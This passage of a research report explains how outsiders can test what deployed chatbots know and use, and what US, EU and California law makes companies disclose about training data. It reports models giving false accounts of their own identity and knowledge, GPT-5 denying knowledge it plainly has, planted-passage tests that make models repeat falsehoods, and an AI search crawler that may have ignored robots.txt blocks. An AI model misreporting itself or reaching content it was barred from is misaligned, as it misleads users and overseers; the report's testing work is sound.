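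It's less clear that post-training added modern facts. Post-training raised the share of events talkie could recall from 8.8% to 53.3% for events before its cutoff, and from 0.3% to 0.9% for later events. The much larger gain for earlier events suggests that post-training mainly taught the model to answer questions with what it had already learned.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep all modern influence out of TypewriterLM's answers. Each answer in its post-training examples could use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions for these answers, and people checked the questions for later knowledge. After being fine-tuned on those examples, TypewriterLM generated questions for a much larger set. The method still depends on modern models to select good examples, but they have little chance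 to add modern facts to the answers.

In one comparison, the restriction reduced the model's ability only slightly. A modern model judged TypewriterLM's answers against those of GPT-1900, which was trained on unrestricted answers from a modern model, and preferred TypewriterLM's 46.5% of the time. The makers of a catechism chatbot could use the same method in post-training. Luo and colleagues took some of their example conversations from old catechisms, which are already written as questions and answers.

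## Testing from outside what a deployed system knows

The developers of historical models such as talkie publish the intended cutoff date of their training data. Users of a scripture chatbot or a legal tool usually can't see its corpus or instructions, and often don't know which general model it runs on. They can still learn a good deal from its answers to well-chosen questions, and a tester who controls the corpus can learn more.

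### Why asking the product is weak evidence

Asking a chatbot what model it runs on and what it learned from is an unreliable test. The model has no record of its training to look up, so it generates a likely answer from its weights and its context, which may include an instruction to introduce itself as, say, an assistant trained on church documents.

Models without such an instruction also make mistakes. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists open models that gave a false identity when asked. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini said it was GPT-4, Falcon 40B named OpenAI, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes other false claims models make about themselves, such as having another model's abilities or being affiliated with the wrong company. Models in *STEMMA* (2026) that named the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI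 or Google. This is probably because the web contains many conversations with these companies' chatbots.

Some newer models do better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. But the researchers tested these models directly, without a product maker's instructions. A user of a finished product can't tell a correct answer from one the product maker scripted.

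Models are also unreliable when reporting what they know. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as share prices and inflation rates. They asked each model to pick the right value from a short list. In a separate question, they offered every value twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a guess. They scored accuracy only on facts that a model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's figure, and corrected for the most common outcome of interest-rate decisions. With these adjustments, guessing would score about 27%.

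GPT-5 scored 76% but chose an "I know" option for only 38% of the facts. It picked the right value for 61% of the remaining facts. The small model Qwen3-8B instead chose "I know" for 71% of the facts but scored only 36%.

An instruction can change a model's claims about its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if on a given past date, the share of answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Asked to predict Intel's share price for the end of January 2021 as if it were December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing the outcome but chose the correct price, $55.51. An instruction such as "You know only the Bible" might have the same effect on a scripture chatbot.

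### Questions the named source cannot answer

A better test is to ask for something that the source doesn't contain:

1. Write questions whose answers lie outside the named source, and have someone who knows the text confirm this.
2. Put each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers aren't in the context.
3. Record whether the product abstains, gives a correct outside fact or makes an unsupported claim.

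One correct, specific answer about something the claimed source doesn't cover is strong evidence of outside content. If a chatbot said to use only the Bhagavad Gita can name the winner of the 2022 football World Cup, the answer did not come from the poem. It could have come from the model's weights, a web search or a document the maker didn't mention, and the test identifies which one only if the other two are ruled out.

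A filter can easily block questions about football, however, and a product that refuses to discuss it may still add outside knowledge to an answer about forgiveness. Questions closer to the source reveal more. A tester could ask a chatbot based on Luther's Small Catechism what year Luther married. The catechism doesn't give the year, but a filter is likely to let the question through.

Suppose a tester asks 300 such questions and finds no outside knowledge in any answer. If the true rate is p, the probability of 300 clean answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

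(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If none of the answers to 300 questions cont
 outside knowledge, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate on such questions is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce 300 clean answers less than 5% of the time. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean answers. If one of the 300 answers did contain outside knowledge, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

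This calculation assumes that the 300 questions are a random sample of a larger set. Three hundred rewordings of the question about Luther's wedding would test only one fact. The calculation also assumes that the product doesn't change during the test and that the grader notices outside knowledge whenever it appears. If the grader misses half the cases, the limit doubles to about 2%.

The limit applies only to the kind of question the tester sampled. Questions in another language, questions that hint at an answer and follow-up questions after a refusal would each need their own sample. Off-source questions show whether a product abstains when it has no relevant passage, but not how much it adds when it has one. In the engineering study by Oestreich and colleagues, over 40% of the claims in answers with a relevant passage came from neither the passages nor the request. An auditor who can see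 the retrieved passages can measure that share directly, but an ordinary user can't.

A clean result also doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. The model abstains because of its instructions or post-training, and the fact may still be in its weights. In the test by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the facts from the period its training data covered, but picked the right value for 75% of the facts it had denied knowing. It denied knowing all of the later facts, which it couldn't have learned, and picked the right value for 33% of them, close to chance.

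A tester can use the same method by asking the chatbot 100 factual questions with four options each, such as the year of Luther's wedding. If the wrong options are as plausible as the right ones, guessing would get about 25 right, and a score of 45 would be more than four standard deviations above that. But this test would also fail if the product refused to guess.

### Planting a false fact

Google's NotebookLM and similar tools let users supply the documents, so a tester can run the altered-passage test from the retrieval studies on them. The tester picks a fact that the general model can almost certainly give without the document, and changes it everywhere it occurs in the document, including the title and headings. If the product still answers with the real fact, the answer very probably came from the model's weights. Running the test again with the original document shows whether the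 product can find the passage.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested general models this way with 3,629 questions about news events. For each question they had a true passage, a false passage and one that didn't contain the answer. They also varied the instructions. One version told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed. Another told it to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain. The table covers events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' stated cutoffs:

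| Model | Gave planted answer: "use both" | Gave planted answer: "check, then use passage" | Correct with true passage: "use both" | Correct with true passage: "check, then use passage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

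A planted answer counts as an error here, as in ClashEval, though it would usually be a success in a narrow-source product. The same model can give answers that appear to follow its library or depart from it, depending on instructions the user never sees. A result therefore applies to the product as its maker had configured it on the day of the test, not to the general model.

One question was which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in April 2021. The true passage named the America First Caucus, and the false one named the "Freedom First Caucus". When told to use both sources, o4-mini gave the real name with either passage. When told to check the passage first, it abstained with the true passage and repeated the invented name with the false one.

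A model that repeats a planted fact may still have the real one in its weights. On 552 questions with a false passage, GPT-5.1 answered correctly under the first instruction but gave the planted answer under the second. When a third instruction warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge, it answered 546 of them correctly. A product that passes the test may therefore fail when a user remarks that the document could contain mistakes.

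Like the memorisation ratio, this test is uninformative if the model never learned the real fact. Lai and Huang found that, without a passage, models correctly answered at most 10% of questions about events after their cutoffs. They gave the planted answer 72% to 94% of the time, even when told to use both sources. The planted fact should also be plausible, because models in ClashEval resisted absurd ones.

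The percentages are approximate. Google's Gemini both wrote the passages and graded the answers. No person checked the grades, although a second model agreed with 92% of a sample of them.

### Emptying the library

A tester can find out whether a model needs the library for a particular answer by asking the same question with the documents removed. Lai and Huang did the equivalent by asking every question without a passage. The five models were right between 41% and 78% of the time on the events in the table. If a model can answer a question correctly without the passage, a correct answer with the passage is no evidence that the model used it.

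If a model gives the same answer with and without the documents, it didn't need them to produce that answer, but it may still have used them when it had them. Answers also vary by chance, so the tester should ask each question several times both with and without the documents. Lai and Huang asked each question only once without a passage.

Some products won't answer without documents. The software may return a fixed message before the question reaches the model, which would look as if the model had abstained perfectly. Replacing the documents with irrelevant ones avoids this problem, but the retrieval studies found that irrelevant text can itself make a model use outside knowledge less or more. It is safer to test both with no documents and with irrelevant ones.

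Users can run this test on NotebookLM but not on Magisterium AI, because only Longbeard can remove its library. As a partial substitute, they can ask a general model the same questions, as Ang did with ChatGPT and Gemini.

### Dating the model's latest knowledge

Developers often state a cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source best matches. They took 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well each model predicted each version. Their measure was perplexity:

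perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁))

T is the number of tokens, and wₜ is the token at position t. Low perplexity means the model assigned the text a high probability, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff.

Models trained on the Pile, an open corpus, matched its Wikipedia copy from March 2020. The RedPajama models' corpus included a Wikipedia copy from 2023, but the models best matched versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in that corpus was older than 2023. Web crawls pick up old copies of articles from other sites, and software for removing duplicates misses copies with small differences. A tax chatbot could therefore run on a model that has a recent cutoff but mostly reflects older rules.

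Some tests need the probability of each token, which most finished products don't reveal. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) needs only a model's answers. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked them by hand and kept 1,713 about unpredictable events, roughly seven a week. The same language model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical procedure looked for dates at which the average score dropped sharply.

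Scores for xAI's Grok-4 dropped in late 2024, which agrees with the company's stated cutoff of November 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered November 2023. GPT-OSS-120B's scores dropped in September 2023, but OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that different training stages may have used data from different periods.

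The cutoff date a test finds also depends on its questions. Pęzik and colleagues used news events and put Llama 3.3's likely cutoff at October 2023, but in the test by Qian and colleagues, the model's accuracy on financial figures fell to chance after mid-2021. The news events had each appeared in about ten outlets, while fewer pages probably mention a particular month's exchange rate.

Dating the model works well on a product whose source is old, since any knowledge of 2024 in a scripture chatbot must come from outside that source. A changed date can also show that the maker has replaced the general model. But a web search or a recently updated library would make the model look newer than it is, and refusals can make it look older. Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% around its cutoff, so its score dropped partly because it was trained to decline questions about recent events.

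### Was a particular text in the corpus?

A publisher or church may want to know whether a developer trained a model on one of its texts. Researchers call this problem membership inference. The simplest methods score a text by how well the model predicts it, since a model should predict text better if it was trained on it. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

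Early studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but often compared old web pages in the corpus with newer ones outside it. A program can tell these apart by the dates and names in them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "blind" methods, which never use the model, can do far better than the published methods on the same tests.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) removed such clues. They used OLMo 2, whose whole corpus is public, and matched texts from the corpus with outside texts for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. They also dropped outside texts that shared many 13-token sequences with the corpus. The best two of 18 methods tied at an average AUC of only 0.68. One of them, which divides the model's prediction penalty by the text's compressed size, scored 0.59 on ordinary pretraining text and did better mainly on collections of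 maths problems. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups again, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

Better methods help only a little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, each on a random half of a collection of web text. For any given text, some of these models had seen it and others had not. If ℓ is the penalty that the model under test gives the text, the method compares how typical ℓ is of each group:

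Λ = p(ℓ | text in training) / p(ℓ | text not in training)

A high Λ suggests that the model was trained on the text. But the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models of every size trained in the usual way, with a single pass over the data. One text among millions changes the weights very little, and a model can predict an unseen text well if its training data included similar ones. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

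A well-known catechism probably occurs many times in a web corpus, so it should be easier to detect than a single blog post. Detecting it wouldn't show whether the developer used the church's own edition or one of the copies. Asking the model to complete distinctive phrases, as Waight and colleagues did with state media, is more practical than tests that need token probabilities, but it detects only text the model has memorised.

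### Tracing an answer to open training data

With a public corpus, nobody has to guess what is in it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches the training data of the OLMo models, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, for passages that match an answer word for word. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur verbatim in the training data.
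2. Keep the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the question and the whole answer.

When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, for example, a search tool found web pages in the corpus with the same words. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the corpus is indexed in a kind of alphabetical order.

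Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the fact from other pages that word it differently, which OLMoTrace would miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a May 2026 paper, shows that simple rewording can weaken OLMoTrace's performance on computer code. After the researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace still did well on stretches of 7 tokens, but on stretches longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method.

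The tool also requires the full training data. A maker who built a catechism chatbot on OLMo could offer users this search, but one who rents a model from OpenAI or Google can't. Even with OLMo, a quotation from the catechism would probably be in both the chatbot's library and the training data, so a match alone wouldn't show which one the model had used.

### Identifying the underlying model

An outsider who knows which general model a product runs on can look up that model's stated cutoff and other people's tests of it. Pasquini and colleagues identify models by asking eight questions whose answers differ between models but stay much the same when a product's maker adds instructions or retrieval. Questions about the model's own training work well even when the replies are made up, because different models make up different things. Their program recognised 42 model versions with over 95%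 accuracy.

The method may do less well on altered models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to rank the models that each of 22 models might derive from. The right parent came first in only 5 cases and among the top three in 11. Recognising a version from a known list is probably easier than working out which model another derives from. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98% accuracy in identifying the base model from a few turns of ordinary conversation.

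Very short answers can be enough. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, repeatedly asked 165 models for a random number, colour or city in four languages. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own favourites. If P and Q are the answer distributions of two models, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the distance between the models is

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

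The measure of difference between two answer distributions is 0 when they are identical and, with entropy in bits, 1 when they have no answers in common. When Bruckner set the threshold so that the test wrongly rejected genuine models as often as it wrongly accepted impostors, each error rate was 7.3%. The data for all 165 models cost under $35. The test couldn't distinguish the answers of one company's flagship model from those of an open Qwen model.

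A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match. In 10 of 34 comparisons, two providers that offered the same model under the same name differed on the test by more than would be expected even of different models. The providers may have compressed the weights differently to save money. Bruckner also controlled the instructions and switched off step-by-step reasoning, which the user of a finished product can't do. A scripture chatbot might decline to name a random city.

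Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, shows how a promising test can fail on new cases. Many services report how many tokens a prompt contained, and related models often split text in the same way, so the test compares their counts. In a first set of 12 pairs of models, matching counts separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. In a second set of 12, only six pairs returned enough data, and the test recognised two of the four related pairs. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of related pairs it would recognise runs from 15% to 85%. Chen treated the missing data as uninformative, not as a sign that the models differed. Auditors should treat refusals and error messages the same way.

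### How Composer 2's base model came out

The best-known recent discovery of this kind involved Composer 2, a model launched in March 2026 by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. According to VentureBeat, Cursor presented the model as evidence that it was a serious AI research lab, but didn't mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn discovered this without any statistics, by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and reading the model's identifier in an outgoing request.

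Both companies confirmed the connection, which the identifier alone couldn't establish because a label can be out of date. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's statement of 20 March that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, put the base model's share of the computing behind Composer 2 at about a quarter. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining rather than of the total computing. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says that the successor, Composer 2.5, is also based on Kimi K2.5.

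Moonshot's training accounted for a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, but its corpus probably supplied most of what the model knows about subjects other than code, because Cursor's own training presumably concentrated on code. Thomson similarly got a good deal of its ability from Qwen.

Fynn's method worked because the identifier passed through the user's computer. A chatbot on a website normally contacts the general model from the maker's server, where users can't see the request.

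### The Tow Center test

For products that search the web, outsiders can also test which sources the software reaches. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

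Some publishers had blocked certain tools through robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers which pages to leave alone. Perplexity Pro nevertheless identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to access. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, although that publisher blocked its crawler and had no agreement with the company. Nobody could guess a headline and a web address by luck, so the information must have reached the tools somehow. There are several possible routes:

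- The crawler ignored robots.txt. CJR says that this may have happened with National Geographic and mentions earlier reports of the same behaviour. Perplexity says that it respects the file.
- The tool found a copy elsewhere. ChatGPT, which USA Today blocks, cited a version of a USA Today article on Yahoo News.
- Another page quoted or discussed the article and gave its details.
- The tool got the headline and link from another company's search index, without visiting the page.
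- The general model had learned the article in training. This is an unlikely source for exact web addresses, and it is impossible for articles published after the model's cutoff.

The test can't distinguish between these routes. The researchers gave each tool each excerpt only once. They could see the publishers' robots.txt files, but not any other blocking tools the publishers used.

Copies also matter for products with a list of permitted websites, as Truth Search AI appears to have. If a permitted site republishes another outlet's article, the text can reach the model even if that outlet isn't on the list.

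A publisher could narrow the possibilities by putting a new page with an invented sentence on a site that blocks both the tool's crawler and all search engines. If the tool identified the sentence soon afterwards, it could not have learned the sentence in training or found it in an older copy. The server records would show who had fetched the page, though a crawler that ignores robots.txt might also hide its name.

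## What the law makes companies disclose

Outsiders may need hundreds of test questions to work out facts that a company could state in one sentence, such as which general model its product runs on. As of December 2026, neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on training data clearly requires the maker of an ordinary scripture chatbot to disclose such facts. Both laws put most of their duties on the developer of the general model. False-advertising law applies to chatbot makers, but it mostly covers the claims they choose to make.

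### The Workado case

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, settled a case against Workado, a company that had misdescribed how a borrowed model was trained. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. Its advertisements said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, and was 98.3% accurate.

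According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build, train or fine-tune the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text, but they had also published results for other kinds of writing. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC compared the second figure to a coin toss, which is fair for AI-written text but not for the tool as a whole. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model classified 95.8% of the human texts correctly (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), so it seldom mislabelled human writing as AI-written.

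Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 normally lasts 20 years and contains no fine or refund. Its main terms are:

- Workado may not make claims about how well its AI detectors work unless the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time.
- It must keep that evidence, including records of how it kept training data out of its tests.
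- It must email its subscribers about the settlement.
- It must report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more.

Two campaign groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The second group also wanted Workado to publish how well the tool worked on its website. The FTC declined, saying the order already required evidence for any claim.

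In May 2025, the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) described the order as requiring Workado to post a statement describing its evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although one clause still mentions it by name and the FTC told commenters that it had made no modifications. The May description may have followed an earlier draft. Under the final terms, the FTC can ask to see Workado's evidence, but customers have no right to it.

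### Applying the case to "only" claims

The complaint describes the false training claim in detail, but its single count concerns accuracy, and the order restricts only claims about effectiveness. The case therefore doesn't establish that a false "trained on" claim is unlawful by itself. It also has less weight than a court ruling because it was a settlement.

The FTC generally treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. "Trained only on scripture" would probably be deceptive by this standard if the product runs on a general model. Some people would choose the product because of this claim, and the maker can easily find out that it is false.

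The claim "draws only on scripture" is harder to judge because it has two plausible meanings. If users take it to mean that the software searches only scripture, the maker can support it with records of what went into the context. If they take it to mean that nothing else shapes the answers, it is false for any product built on a general model. To support the narrower claim that the answers contain no outside knowledge, the maker would need to test the finished product. If it answered 300 off-source questions without using outside knowledge, the maker could say that it rarely does so on questions of that kind, but not that it never does. LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free linked citations had a similar ambiguity.

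Workado's mistake was to rely on someone else's test results for a different kind of text. The maker of a catechism chatbot would make much the same mistake if it supported its claims with OpenAI's scores on general knowledge questions.

The FTC's powers mostly don't extend to non-profits, so a church or university that gives a chatbot away may fall outside them. The FTC also has a harder time challenging a maker who says nothing about the underlying model than one who describes it falsely, though leaving out an important fact can be deceptive too.

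### The European Union's public summary

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. According to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), the requirement applies to models placed on the EU market from 2 August 2025, while developers of older models have until 2 August 2027.

Developers have to fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), which has three parts. The first identifies the company and model and gives the amount of training data in very broad bands. For text, the highest band is anything above 10 trillion tokens. The second covers sources, including public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, user data and synthetic data (text or other material that a model generated). The third describes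 how the developer handled copyright and illegal content.

For crawled pages, the developer must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list could confirm that a large news site or encyclopedia was in the corpus, but a small diocese's website would probably fall below the cutoff. The template doesn't require developers to report how much of the text about a given subject came from each domain.

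OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) states under "model dependencies" that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. That rules out inherited weights, but not training on text that earlier models wrote. This field would reveal more about a model such as Thomson, which began as Qwen.

OpenAI also says that its account of the types and quantities of training data applies to GPT-6 Astra and all later releases in the model's lifecycle. A user would therefore be unlikely to learn from the summary why a scripture chatbot's answers changed when its maker switched from one release to the next. The user would also have to know that the chatbot ran on GPT-6 Astra, which the summary doesn't state.

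### What makers learn, and when they become developers

Article 53 requires a model's developer to tell companies that build on the model more than it tells the public. The developer must give these companies documentation that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limits. The documentation must include the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected it. A company that builds a chatbot on the model doesn't have to pass this information on to users.

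Developers of free, open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary. A company that downloads an open model, as Longbeard apparently did for Magisterium AI, may therefore know little more about its training data than the public does.

A company that modifies another company's model can take on a developer's duties itself. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold by the computing used for training. With C_orig for the original model's training and C_mod for the modification, the company becomes a developer in its own right if

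C_mod > C_orig / 3

The duties apply only if the original training accounts for less than three quarters of the total. They cover only the modification, so the company has to describe the data it added but not the original corpus.

Lee Robinson put Kimi K2.5's share of the computing behind Cursor's Composer 2 at about a quarter. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the original model's, well over the threshold. Thomson probably falls below it. Its continued pretraining used 200 billion tokens. If each token took as much computing as in Qwen's training, this step alone would cross the threshold only if Qwen was trained on fewer than 600 billion tokens, and modern corpora run to trillions. Thomson's later reinforcement learning would also count, however. Fine-tuning on one Bible, about a million tokens, would use less than a millionth of the original computing,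 and adding a library or instructions involves no training.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its answers change. In the Llama 2 experiment, 6,400 state media documents were enough to change most answers to questions in Chinese. A company could make a similar change to a commercial model and stay far below the computing threshold, so it would not have to publish a summary of the documents it added.

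The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a developer and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer for an inadequate summary, but it can't fine the maker of a scripture chatbot for failing to mention the developer whose model the chatbot uses.

### California's twelve items

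California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets before they release a system to Californians or substantially modify one. It also applies to free systems and to releases going back to January 2022. The twelve required items, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces, fall into four groups:

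- Origin: who supplied or owns the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- Content: the types of data, their approximate amount, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information.
- Dates: when the developer collected the data and first used them.
- Use: how the data serve the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or altered them, and whether it used synthetic data.

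California's law has a lower threshold for modifications than the EU's. Under section 3110 of the California Civil Code, fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what a system does or how well it does it. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify other developers' models to check whether they have to comply. A maker who fine-tunes a model on scripture might therefore have to describe that scripture, even if the training took only an hour.

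The law is less clear about a maker who rents a model and adds only retrieval and instructions. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who designs or produces an AI system or service, which could cover this maker. But developers must document the data they used for training, and this maker has trained nothing in the ordinary sense. Because the statute's definition of training also includes testing, a literal reading could require the maker to describe its test questions but not the corpus behind the answers.

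The first disclosures gave little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its systems together. It lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the scale as trillions of tokens. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". It answers the question about purpose by saying that these further the company's mission to combine emotional and raw intelligence, but this doesn't describe any data. Inflection also mentions "synthetic distilled data", which usually means text from another model. The case of Qwen 2.5 suggested that such text may pass on the other model's habits.

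QuillBot, a company known for its writing tool, also publishes a disclosure page, *AI Models and Training Data*. It organises the page as questions a customer might ask, such as how the company acquired its data.

### xAI's legal challenge

The statute sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. Elon Musk's xAI sued before the statute took effect. In January 2026 it asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing the statute against the company while the case continued.

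Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely than political speech. California would still have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. Bernal found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but not a likelihood. xAI had also complained that it's unclear whether the law covers systems licensed from other developers. Bernal left that question open because xAI hadn't claimed to have any such systems.

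xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remained in force, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for California would leave the constitutional questions open. A ruling for xAI could reach further. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that it could undermine other AI disclosure laws across the country.

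### Trade secrets and cost

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets. It gives legal data as an example. Most developers might use court websites, but one that also found a less obvious collection, or assembled its own set of legal briefs, could train a better model. If it had to name those sources, rivals could go and get them.

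A detailed list could plausibly reveal trade secrets, but the general descriptions that companies have published are much less likely to. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without apparent difficulty. If California accepts such descriptions, xAI would have to show why complying would reveal its secrets when its competitors gave up none. xAI itself posted a limited disclosure that it says reveals no trade secrets, but it fears that California will demand more.

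In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy raises a different objection, that much of what xAI calls proprietary is personal data and copyrighted work it got from other people. This is a strong point about fairness but a weaker one about trade secrets, because a new combination of public sources can itself be a trade secret.

Lawmakers could also protect trade secrets while still requiring disclosure. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53, another California AI law, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. A state could instead require developers to give full details to a regulator and a shorter version to the public.

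xAI says that to comply it would have to find, catalogue and summarise the datasets behind every model released since 2022, and that older models would take more work. It adds that the law doesn't define "dataset" or specify whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. Both complaints have some merit. OpenAI's broad categories take little work to compile, but they leave out most of what an outside researcher would want to know.

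### Can a list of datasets predict an answer?

xAI also argues that the law does little for consumers, who care about how a model performs. The company says that reports from developers or outside certifiers who test the models would help more. Judge Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of information about datasets. Someone might check, for example, whether a model had learned from medical data. He also accepted that later evidence might show high-level summaries to be of limited use.

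Earlier experiments support xAI on this narrower point. A list of datasets doesn't reliably predict what a model says, since models with different lists often behave alike and models with the same list often behave differently.

The three models that Ceron and colleagues compared would look quite different on such lists because their training texts don't overlap. But their pretraining corpora had almost the same political leaning, so choosing between the models by their lists would have made little political difference.

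The same model can also behave in very different ways. Lai and Huang made o4-mini repeat planted falsehoods far more often just by changing its instructions. Researchers made Qwen much more politically neutral when they turned it into Snowdon, but this would have added only a set of preference examples to a list of its training data. Within hours, the America.gov chatbot stopped answering questions about elections.

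A list of websites also doesn't show which text was copied from elsewhere. Li and colleagues counted Chinese state media by publisher and found a much smaller share than Waight and colleagues, who searched a different corpus for matching wording. Copied text may explain the difference. The EU's domain list would identify only the sites that published the copies, and OpenAI's California summary would describe them only as "publicly available data".

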